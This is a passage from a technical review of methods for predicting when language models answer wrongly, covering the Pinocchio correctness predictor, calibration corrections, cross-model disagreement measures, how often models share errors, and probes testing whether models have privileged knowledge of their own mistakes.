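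Hayes and colleagues also tested Pinocchio on 13 models that were absent from the training data. The average AUROC was 0.814, and the scores for the closed models were:

| Closed model absent from training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.863 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.807 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.804 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.783 |

GPT-6 Astra came out after Pinocchio was trained, and the result for it is based on 380 held-out questions. The paper is less clear about whether the questions for most other models were held out. If some were in the training data with other models' marked answers, the AUROCs for those models could be too high.

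A text-only version of Pinocchio with 0.8 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.861 on the text answers, while the 8-billion-parameter version had 0.859 on text and images. The smaller model's result is surprising because a model that size can't solve olympiad problems or doctoral-level science questions. It is probably relying on the kind of question and on features of the answer's text that tend to go with mistakes, rather than checking whether most answers are right.

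### Why weaker models improve transfer

Pinocchio transferred much worse when its training data came only from the strongest models. Hayes and colleagues compared three training sets on the same 11 unseen models:

| Models in the training data | Average AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Four strong models | 0.649 |
| The same, plus GPT-5-mini | 0.778 |
| The same, plus GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B | 0.814 |

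The amount of data is unlikely to explain the first jump. Adding GPT-5-mini increased the number of examples by only about 24%, and in a separate test 5,000 examples were enough for 96% of the full performance. The kind of data probably matters more. Many of the unseen models are small or old, such as Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that older models differ from newer ones in knowledge and writing style. A strong model's wrong answer may be a fluent derivation with one bad step, while a weaker model's may rest on a misreading of the question or a made-up fact. A predictor trained only on strong models has few examples of the weaker models' errors to learn from.

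Another possible reason is that strong models tend to fail on the same very hard questions. A predictor trained on those models can do well by learning which questions are hard. A weaker model adds wrong answers to questions that the others got right, so the predictor has to learn more from the answers themselves. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The gains were largest for weaker targets such as Mistral 7B, so a customer of a frontier model would probably see less than the full improvement from 0.649 to 0.814.

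### How much do the names help?

Removing the names of the benchmark and the target model lowers Pinocchio's AUROC from 0.863 to 0.813. Removing only the model's name lowers it to 0.850, so most of the drop comes from removing the benchmark's name. Hospitals and law firms can name the model they use, but their questions don't come with a benchmark name, so 0.813 is the more relevant figure for them.

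The benchmark's name is useful because the benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. The targets got 17% of the questions right on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 88% on MMMU, which has college-level questions with images. Based on the accuracies that Hayes and colleagues report, a predictor that scored each answer by its benchmark's average accuracy alone would have an AUROC of about 0.75 on the test set, higher than any of the alternatives they tested. Those alternatives weren't given the benchmark's name, so part of Pinocchio's lead comes from this extra information.

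A benchmark's name can't help rank answers within that benchmark. Pinocchio's average AUROC within benchmarks was 0.793, but it ranged from 0.557 on the image questions from Humanity's Last Exam to 0.958 on LiveBench, a regularly updated mix of mathematics, coding and reasoning. On the doctoral-level science questions of GPQA it was 0.653. A company that uses a model for one kind of task should expect an AUROC closer to these figures than to 0.863, but they vary too much to predict its value in advance.

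Hayes and colleagues also trained versions without some of the benchmarks and then tested them on the missing ones. When they left out five at a time, the average AUROC was almost the same on the missing benchmarks (0.875) as on the others (0.877). But the training data often still included a benchmark similar to a missing one. For example, one version was trained without MathVista or MathVision but with MathVerse, which also tests mathematics with diagrams. When the researchers left out whole subject areas, the AUROC was lower than for unseen models.

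### Does the predictor use the answer?

If Pinocchio only recognized hard questions, it couldn't help a user choose between two conflicting answers. Hayes and colleagues tested whether it does more than that, using 397 questions that at least one training model got right and at least one got wrong. A predictor that used only the question would score all answers to a question the same, for an AUROC of 0.5. Pinocchio's average AUROC within a question was 0.726, so it must use something other than the question.

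Pinocchio could still be relying on the target model's name, since some models are right more often than others. To test this, the researchers put each answer under the other models' names and scored it again. Pinocchio's scores still predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.705.

This test doesn't rule out the possibility that Pinocchio relies on writing style. Claude Opus 5's answers may be recognizable under any name, and Pinocchio could have learned that answers in that style are usually right. This would help it choose between models, but not detect the errors of a single model. Differences in style between models couldn't help Xi and colleagues' probe, which had an AUROC of about 0.65 on answers to the same question that all came from one model.

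Hayes and colleagues also tested Pinocchio with the question left blank. Its AUROC was still 0.805, which they take as a sign that it mostly uses the answer. But Pinocchio still had the benchmark's name, which is very informative by itself. In another test, removing or adding phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" changed the AUROC by less than 0.02, so Pinocchio doesn't depend much on obvious hedging.

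### Are the probabilities calibrated?

Hayes and colleagues describe Pinocchio as far better calibrated than raw stated confidence. That is true, but raw stated confidence is a weak baseline for calibration, because it is easy to correct with a few marked answers. One standard correction, called Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers to the scores. Another, isotonic regression, fits a series of steps that can only go up. The results on the 1,953 test answers were:

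| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Once corrected, stated confidence is much better calibrated than Pinocchio. It still isn't very useful, because most of the corrected values are probably close to the average accuracy, and always reporting that average would give a Brier score of about 0.25. Pinocchio has a lower Brier score because it is much better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. A sensible comparison would correct both. In a related test, correcting Pinocchio with 100 marked answers per target reduced its average ECE from 0.103 to 0.064.

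Pinocchio's probabilities were much worse calibrated for models it hadn't seen. On four open models, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.213 and 0.296. With 100 marked answers from each model, Platt scaling reduced it to between 0.066 and 0.081, and isotonic regression to between 0.052 and 0.062.

A likely cause is that the new models are right less often than those in the training data. Suppose the accuracy was $a$ in training and is $a'$ for the new model, but right and wrong answers otherwise look the same as before. A predicted probability $p$ should then become $p'$, where

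$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)}$$

If accuracy falls from 50% to 20%, the last factor is 0.25. A prediction of 0.8 should then be 0.5, and a prediction of 0.5 should be 0.2. The order of the answers doesn't change, so the AUROC can stay high while every probability is too high. So few labels can correct most of the error because the main thing to learn is the new model's accuracy, which a hundred labeled answers are enough to estimate to within about 5 percentage points.

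When Hayes and colleagues left whole subject areas out of training, the ECE was 0.271. The same correction, Platt scaling, reduced it to 0.050 with about 100 labels from the new area, but couldn't restore the ranking that Pinocchio had lost.

### What it costs to keep a predictor running

Most of the cost comes from marking answers, and little from computation. Training Pinocchio took two to three hours on four graphics processors, and scoring an answer takes about a tenth of a second. Hayes and colleagues kept the cost of marking low by using benchmarks that already had reference answers, so a program could grade 15 of the 20 benchmarks. GPT-5-mini graded the other five using written criteria.

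A law firm's own questions have no such reference answers. If a lawyer needs five minutes to check an answer, marking 100 takes about a day, and marking 32,419 would take about 2,700 hours. A language model can grade them faster, but the predictor will then learn to predict that model's grades, including its mistakes.

Needing labelled examples for each new dataset is less of a problem for a company that already has them. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that needs a new classifier for each dataset, and argues that this is usually acceptable because a company needs a representative set of labelled examples to test its system anyway. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) treats the cost of new labels as a more serious obstacle, and tests how well calibration carries over between four question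 sets without them.

The target models also change. Someone has to collect and mark answers from each new version, because labels for an old model's answers don't apply to a new model's. Pinocchio's result for GPT-6 Astra suggests a new release doesn't always require retraining. Hayes and colleagues recommend first testing the existing predictor on a marked sample, then recalibrating it if only the probabilities are off, or fine-tuning it if the ranking has worsened.

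A hundred answers are enough to recalibrate but not to test the ranking well. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.045, so a drop to 0.75 could easily go unnoticed. To detect a drop of that size, a customer would need several hundred marked answers after each major update.

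## What does agreement or disagreement among several models show?

Comparing several models' answers requires only their text, whereas correctness predictors need many answers graded for correctness and a reader model has to be open. A customer can therefore check one closed frontier model against another, and may catch mistakes that the model being checked makes every time.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, give the example of a model asked whether 3691 is prime, which it is. The model answered that it isn't, because 7 and 13 divide it. Further samples also answered "no", although one gave the divisors as 7 and 19. Self-consistency therefore gives the wrong answer a perfect score. A second model answered correctly, and so did the first model when the question was worded differently.

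Their method uses both kinds of check. A language model writes ten rewordings of the question, and the target and a second model each answer them. A language model then compares each new question-answer pair with the original pair, because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another. The score rises with the share of new pairs that conflict with the original.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 with two sets of 250 questions, and marked the answers by hand. The second models were the open models Falcon-7B and Guanaco-33B. The table shows the AUROC:

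| What the original answer is compared with | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more samples from GPT-3.5 | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| GPT-3.5's answers to the rewordings | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Falcon-7B's answers | 0.830 | 0.675 |
| Guanaco-33B's answers | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| GPT-3.5's answers to the rewordings, plus Guanaco-33B's answers | 0.870 | 0.772 |

The second model helped a lot on HotpotQA, but on Natural Questions rewording alone did just as well as the full method.

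The paper's much better results on prime numbers are weak evidence, because all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A second model that said "yes" to everything would have caught every wrong "no", and Guanaco-33B caught 94%. In another test, the questions asked whether a given state had ever had a senator from a given college, and the right answer was always "no". Guanaco-33B caught only 46% of the wrong answers and Falcon-7B caught 21%, because both refused to answer many of the questions.

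### Uncertainty within and between models

The 3691 example has no uncertainty within either model, but the two models disagree. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, propose a measure called collaborative entropy that separates these two things. Each of $K$ models answers the question several times, and the answers are grouped by meaning, as for semantic entropy. If $p_i(c)$ is the probability of group $c$ for model $i$, and $\bar{p}(c)$ is the average over the models, then with equal weights

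$$U = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} H(p_i)}_{\text{within models}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{c} p_i(c) \log_2 \frac{p_i(c)}{\bar{p}(c)}}_{\text{between models}}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy. The first term is the models' average semantic entropy, and the second measures how far each model's answers diverge from the average distribution $\bar{p}$. Their sum is the entropy of $\bar{p}$, which is the semantic entropy of all the answers pooled.

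If one model always answers "Canberra" and another always answers "Sydney", each has an entropy of 0, so the first term is 0 bits. The average gives each city a probability of 0.5, so each model's divergence from it is $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit, and the second term is 1 bit. If both models always answer "Sydney", each matches the average and both terms are 0.

| First model | Second model | Within | Between |
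|---|---|---|---|
| Always Canberra | Always Sydney | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Always Sydney | Always Sydney | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Half Canberra, half Sydney | Half Canberra, half Sydney | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 90% Canberra, 10% Sydney | 10% Canberra, 90% Sydney | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

All the rows except the second have a total of 1 bit and differ only in how it is split. When two confident models contradict each other on a question with one right answer, at least one must be wrong, but the measure doesn't show which. The second row would look the same if both models always gave the right answer, so comparing answers alone can't detect an error that all the models share.

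Sun and colleagues treat the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. They acknowledge that this isn't quite right, since a model that doesn't know the answer may guess differently each time, which raises the first term. Differences in style between models can also raise the second.

On 200 TriviaQA questions, the total had an AUROC of 0.683 with two open models, compared with 0.670 for average semantic entropy, a difference too small to mean anything with so few questions. With three models the gap was larger, at 0.772 against 0.687. But when the system answered only the most certain 80%, 90% or 95% of questions, its accuracy was exactly the same with the total as with the first term alone.

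### What a second model adds to repeated sampling

A customer who already samples the target ten times might gain more by analyzing those samples better than by paying for another model. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, tested how much a better analysis could help. They had a small language model score how strongly each sampled answer implied each of the others, which gives a ten-by-ten table for every question. They then trained a neural network on these tables to predict whether the target's answer was wrong. Because the network can learn many different rules, its performance is a rough estimate of the best that any method using only these tables could do.

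The best existing methods came very close to this ceiling, which applies only to methods that compare a model's own samples. Other signals from the same model might do better. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, for example, stated confidence did much better than agreement.

Adding a second model's answers raised the ceiling, even when the second model was weaker than the target. A simple weighted average came close to the new ceiling:

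$$D = (1 - \lambda)\, D_{\text{self}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{cross}}$$

$D_{\text{self}}$ is the average disagreement among the target's own samples, and $D_{\text{cross}}$ is the average disagreement between its samples and the second model's. For 3691, $D_{\text{self}}$ is about 0 and $D_{\text{cross}}$ is about 1, so equal weights give about 0.5. If the second model always gave the true answer, $1 - D_{\text{cross}}$ would be the probability that a sample from the target is right. Real second models make mistakes, so the best $\lambda$ depends on how accurate they are.

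A large second model can cost far more than the target. Checking a 7-billion-parameter target with a 70-billion-parameter model adds ten times the computation of sampling the target alone. Xue and colleagues therefore propose calling the second model only when the first is uncertain:

1. Sample the target ten times and compute $D_{\text{self}}$.
2. If $D_{\text{self}}$ is below a lower threshold, accept the answer. If it is above an upper threshold, mark the answer as wrong.
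3. If it falls between the two, sample the second model and decide using $D_{\text{cross}}$.

Xue and colleagues tested this method with 20 pairs of open models on three sets of factual questions. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUROC over self-consistency was about 0.1 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. The method saved less computation than the paper's phrase "very low computational cost" suggests, because keeping 95% of the gain required calling the second model on 72% to 87% of questions. Calling it on 40% to 49% kept 70% of the gain. Setting the thresholds also requires marked answers, of which they used 400.

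### Errors that the target repeats

This procedure would miss the 3691 error. The target gives the same wrong answer every time, so $D_{\text{self}}$ is close to 0 and the system accepts the answer without calling the second model. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) found in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that a second model's answer is most informative in such cases.

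They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks, including trivia, translation, summarization and mathematics. They measured how similar the target's answers were to each other, $S_{\text{within}}$, and to the other models' answers, $S_{\text{across}}$. Their estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the difference:

$$EU = S_{\text{within}} - S_{\text{across}}$$

If a model's answers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.40 to those of other models, the difference is 0.55. If their similarity to each other is 0.50 and their similarity to other models' answers is still 0.40, the difference is 0.10, and the model's own inconsistency already explains most of the disagreement.

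Hamidieh and colleagues found that in the 5% of cases where the target model was most consistent, the difference was significantly larger for wrong answers than for right ones. When they divided all the cases into three groups by consistency, the difference separated right answers from wrong ones best in the most consistent group. These tests pooled all ten tasks, so part of the effect could come from some tasks being harder than others.

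The overall score adds the difference, $S_{\text{within}} - S_{\text{across}}$, to the target's own inconsistency, $1 - S_{\text{within}}$. The $S_{\text{within}}$ terms cancel and leave $1 - S_{\text{across}}$, so the overall score measures how much the target's answers differ from the other models' answers. With ten samples in total, it had a higher average AUROC than self-consistency on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on translation from German. On SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

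The gains were smaller on tasks where correct answers can differ in content or style, such as questions about scientific papers. Two good summaries of an article may have little in common, so disagreement between them doesn't indicate an error. The method works best when correct answers are similar to each other and incorrect answers vary.

The two papers conflict less than it might seem, because the thresholds in Xue and colleagues' procedure are adjustable. A company worried about repeated errors could set the lower threshold to zero. The second model would then check the most consistent answers. The system would skip this check only for the least consistent answers, which are already suspect, and mark them as wrong. Checking consistent answers matters because repeated errors are common, as Meyer and colleagues' test showed.

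### How often do models share mistakes?

The main objection to all these methods is that models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the 60% rate of matching wrong answers on a leaderboard called HELM. On a second leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

A simple calculation shows how much correlated errors weaken agreement as evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. In the first case, their errors are independent. In the second, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and when both models are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time.

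| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Target is right when the models agree | 98% | 91% |
| Target is right when they disagree | 46% | 38% |
| Share of the target's errors that disagreement catches | 93% | 64% |

Agreement among models is much less reassuring when they share errors, but disagreement is still a strong warning of error. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes how to test models on a company's own application, reaches the same conclusion from practical experience. So a customer can reasonably use disagreement to choose which answers to check, but should be careful about treating agreement as proof.

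Two recent studies report even higher figures for shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single oracle with some noise.

That conclusion is too strong, because of how the study defines an error. It is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose 30% of events happen, and two forecasters who know only this each say 0.3 plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between their errors is then

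$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.95$$

although the forecasters share no mistaken belief about any event. A better sign of shared error is that all three models leaned toward "yes", overestimating its probability by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They would tend to agree with each other on a forecast that was too high.

In the other study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure is hard to compare with Kim and colleagues' 60%. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, any question that only one model failed automatically counts as 100%. Some of the hardest questions were also flawed or depended on a document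 the models didn't have.

A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, above the models' average of about 75% but below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to correlated errors, but the weaker models probably also lowered it, because models that were right less than 60% of the time counted as much as Gemini in the vote.

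Disagreement may still be a useful warning even when the vote does poorly. The vote replaces Gemini's answer, but a customer could keep that answer and use the other models only to decide whether to check it. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so a unanimous answer would have been right at least 95% of the time, even if the models had all chosen the same wrong option on those five. But unanimity was rare. The customer would still have to check more than 200 answers to find between 24 and 29 errors by Gemini, because the weaker models often disagree with it when it is right.

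### Do models from different companies help?

Choosing models from different companies or families reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In Kim and colleagues' HELM data, two models from the same company chose the same wrong option only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after accounting for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect, with the rate more than 13 points higher when each model was one standard deviation more accurate than average. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

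Newer models show a similar pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between the errors of 15 models. On a mix of easier benchmarks, it was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. For rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. In the Colombian study, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

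Models' errors are less correlated when the models differ in ability than when they only come from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For pairs of one frontier model and one small open model, the correlation was only 0.07.

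Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. For $n$ judges with an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten votes from small open models carry about as much information as 3.5 independent votes when their correlation is 0.21. The equivalent number of independent votes can't exceed $1/\rho$, however large $n$ becomes, so with a correlation of 0.56, any number of judges provides less information than two independent ones. The formula describes how precise the average vote is, so a higher result doesn't guarantee a more accurate vote.

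Low correlation isn't enough to make a good second model. A coin flip has no correlation with anyone's errors and is useless as a check. The small open models were right only about 66% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%. Hossain and colleagues' averages make it possible to estimate how well each kind of second model would check a frontier model that is right 92% of the time:

| Second model | Answers flagged by disagreement | Flagged answers that are wrong | Errors caught |
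|---|---|---|---|
| Small open model, 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 35% | 13% | 55% |
| Another frontier model, 92% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 6.5% | 50% | 40% |

The small model catches more errors, but only by flagging a third of all answers. Its AUROC is 0.61 and the frontier model's is 0.68, so the frontier model is the better check overall, despite sharing many more errors. The frontier model also suits someone with little time for checking. These estimates are for a choice between two responses, where two wrong models always agree, but they may disagree when there are more possible answers.

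### Measuring shared mistakes in advance

The company name is a poor guide to how often two models fail together, so a customer could measure this before relying on their agreement. Hossain and colleagues recommend doing so with a small set of trusted examples.

Correlations between pairs of models may understate how often every model in a larger group fails on the same problem. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.1%. Any system that picks one of the models' answers will get those problems wrong. The rate matters less for detecting errors, since the wrong answers can still differ from one another. The relevant measure for detection is how often the other models repeat the target's wrong answer.

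If the target model is accurate, many marked answers are needed to estimate the share of its errors that a second model repeats. A target that is right 90% of the time makes about 100 errors in 1,000 answers. If the second model repeats 40 of them, the estimated share is 40%, with a standard error of about 5 points. With only 100 marked answers, there would be about ten errors and the standard error would be about 15 points.

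Predicting shared mistakes without marking any answers would take much less work. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to do this by compressing text. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' responses became when compressed together instead of separately. Responses with similar patterns compress well together. They adjusted this measure for how often each character appeared, then compared it with the models' shared errors on ten separate benchmarks.

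Pairs of models with more distinct text shared fewer errors. The rank correlation was −0.22 after accounting for ability and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Shared failure, corrected for chance, was about half as high among the most distinct pairs as among the least distinct. A correlation of this size explains only about 5% of the variation in rank, so someone could use the method to shortlist second models but not to predict how many errors a particular pair would miss.

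Another option is to use answers already known to be wrong. *JuryProbe* (2026) measured how often every model on a panel accepted a corrupted claim. In its two main tests, this happened about 3 and 18 times as often as expected by chance. A company could run a similar test by changing dates or amounts in documents it trusts, creating as many errors as it wants without needing an expert to find them. The result may be too optimistic, because a second model can easily reject an invented date but agree with the target on a misconception that both learned from the same text.

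## Does a model know more about its own errors than another model does?

Every method that uses a second model judges an answer without seeing the hidden states of the model that wrote it (the target). If those states contain information about the target's errors that can't be recovered from the text, these methods are limited in accuracy, and only someone with the target's weights can do better. Otherwise, a customer with a good second model and enough answers labeled correct or incorrect could predict the target's errors as well as the company that owns it.

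Researchers call this kind of information privileged knowledge. It isn't obvious what should count as privileged, because a fixed model always computes the same hidden states from the same text. With enough answers marked right or wrong, an outsider could in principle learn how the text relates to the target's errors. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a model as having privileged access if it can report on its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. How well an outside model can predict the target's errors may then depend on how many marked answers the customer has and how large a model they can run. Hidden reasoning sets a firmer limit, because the target's hidden states then depend on text the customer never sees.

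A model can seem to have privileged access when it doesn't. Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and say whether their temperature setting was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always said "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They judged their own setting no more accurately than other models did when given the same sentence.

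### Training models to predict each other's errors

A common test trains two predictors on the same set of a target model's answers, marked right or wrong. One predictor starts from the target's own weights and the other from a different model's. If the target's weights hold information about its errors that the other model's weights lack, the first predictor should be more accurate.

One model may simply be a better reader than the other, so the test has to run in both directions. If $R(A \to B)$ is the AUROC of model $A$ when it predicts model $B$'s errors, the average self-advantage is

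$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(R(A \to A) - R(B \to A)\big) + \big(R(B \to B) - R(A \to B)\big)\Big]$$

If $A$ is the better reader by the same amount for both targets, its extra skill cancels out.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this test on two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text. Each predictor saw only a trivia question and estimated whether the target would know the answer. Xiao and colleagues ran the test on MMLU, with and without showing the predictor the target's answer, before building their predictor for eight models. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the formula to the AUROCs in the two papers.

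| Models A and B | Predictor sees | A predicts A | B predicts A | B predicts B | A predicts B | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 12B models (Kadavath and colleagues) | Question | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.846 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B | Question | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.753 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Question | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.703 | +0.009 |
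| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Question | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.714 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B | Question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.875 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Question and answer | 0.791 | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.804 | −0.014 |

When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen2.5-72B was much better than Llama 3 70B at spotting Llama's errors. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%. Llama usually can't recognize its own wrong answer, because it lacks the knowledge that would have led it to the right one, which Qwen may have. A model with some privileged knowledge of its own errors could therefore still do worse on this version of the test than a model with more general knowledge.

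Removing the answers takes away most of that effect, because the predictor has nothing to check and can only judge whether the target is likely to get the question right. Xiao and colleagues emphasize accuracy here, which was 77.6% when Llama predicted its own success and 78.2% when Qwen predicted Llama's. But a predictor that always predicted that Llama would be right would score about 78%, so these accuracies are weak evidence either way.

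The AUROCs are more informative, and show a self-advantage of about 0.01 in all four question-only comparisons. Each AUROC in the MMLU tests has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so no single result is convincing, but the consistent sign is weak evidence of a small real advantage. This advantage is about the same size as the average loss of 0.013 that Liu and colleagues found when they probed a different model's hidden states instead of the target's own.

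Kadavath and colleagues also looked at the questions that only one of their two models got right, 650 for one model and 826 for the other. Each model's average estimate of its own success was 5 to 7 percentage points higher on the questions that it alone got right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each predictor had learned from its own model's answers, marked right or wrong. Those marks could show that one model is better at sports and the other at geography, and another model trained on the same marks could learn that too.

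Results without any training support the same conclusion as the tests with answers. Xiao and colleagues had five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters judge their own and each other's answers with a yes or no. The average AUROC was 0.685 for a model's own answers and 0.694 for other models' answers. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five.

Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that Mistral 7B, when trained to predict Llama 2 7B's errors, did so better than a Llama 2 7B trained for the same task. They also trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. These classifiers did about as well as probes on the target model's own hidden states. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that what their predictors learned was probably not specific to one model.

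### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that tests like these can miss privileged knowledge. Two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions. A probe on model B can therefore predict model A's errors by detecting whether B is likely to succeed, even if A's hidden states contain information that B's lack.

They tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on five sets of questions. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual recall, since the models received no documents to read. MATH contains competition problems, and GSM1K contains school-level ones. The procedure was:

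1. Have each model answer every question, and mark the answers right or wrong.
2. Pass the question alone through each model, and save the hidden state at its last token for every fifth layer.
3. Train a logistic regression to predict the target's marks from its own hidden states (a self-probe), and others to predict the same marks from the other models' hidden states (outside probes).
4. Compare the self-probe with the best outside probe, first on all questions and then on those where one of the two models was right and the other wrong.

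Across all questions, self-probes and outside probes predicted errors about equally well in most cases. Gemma's self-probe did slightly better than outside probes on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting other models' errors, so they may simply be more informative. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

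On the disagreements, self-probes led in all nine combinations of target and factual question set. Ashuach and colleagues then added the larger Qwen3-32B, both as a target and as an outside source. The table gives the self-probe's lead in AUROC on disagreements, averaged over layers:

| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
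| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

All the leads on TriviaQA and HotpotQA were statistically significant, but on Mintaka only Llama's was. There was no lead on MATH. Replacing the logistic regressions with small neural networks gave the same pattern for the three smaller models.

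The paper reports a factual lead of about 5%, meaning that the self-probe closes about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect 1. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the outside probe scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53, which closes 6.8% of the gap. The outside probes' AUROCs on factual disagreements were all between about 0.46 and 0.56, compared with well over 0.7 on all questions. Since the self-probes' lead was small, they were also not much better than guessing on the disagreements.

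### How much of the lead comes from choosing disagreements?

A simple model of test scores shows what choosing disagreements does. Let $d$ be a question's difficulty, $a_T$ and $a_S$ the general ability of the target and the outside model, and $u_T$ and $u_S$ each model's particular strength on that question, such as having seen the fact often in training. Suppose the log-odds of a right answer are $a_T - d + u_T$ for the target and $a_S - d + u_S$ for the outside model, and that their remaining errors are independent. If exactly one of them is right, the log-odds that it is the target are

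$$(a_T - d + u_T) - (a_S - d + u_S) = a_T - a_S + u_T - u_S$$

Looking only at questions on which the models disagree removes the effect of shared difficulty, so a probe that detects only how hard a question is should do no better than guessing on them. Performance on the factual datasets was roughly at that level, which supports this idea.

But $u_S$ now has a minus sign. Across all questions, signs that the outside model knows the answer suggest that the target is right too, because the question is probably easy. The outside probe learns to use these signs. When the two models disagree, the target is wrong whenever the outside model is right, so the same signs become misleading.

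In an extreme case, this can give an uninformative self-probe a large lead. Suppose both models get 70% of questions right, they are both right or both wrong on 80%, and the outside probe detects perfectly whether the outside model is right. The outside probe's AUROC for the target's errors is 0.76 on all questions but 0 on the 20% where only one model is right. A self-probe that guesses at random would score 0.5 on that 20%, so the target would seem to have a lot of privileged knowledge.

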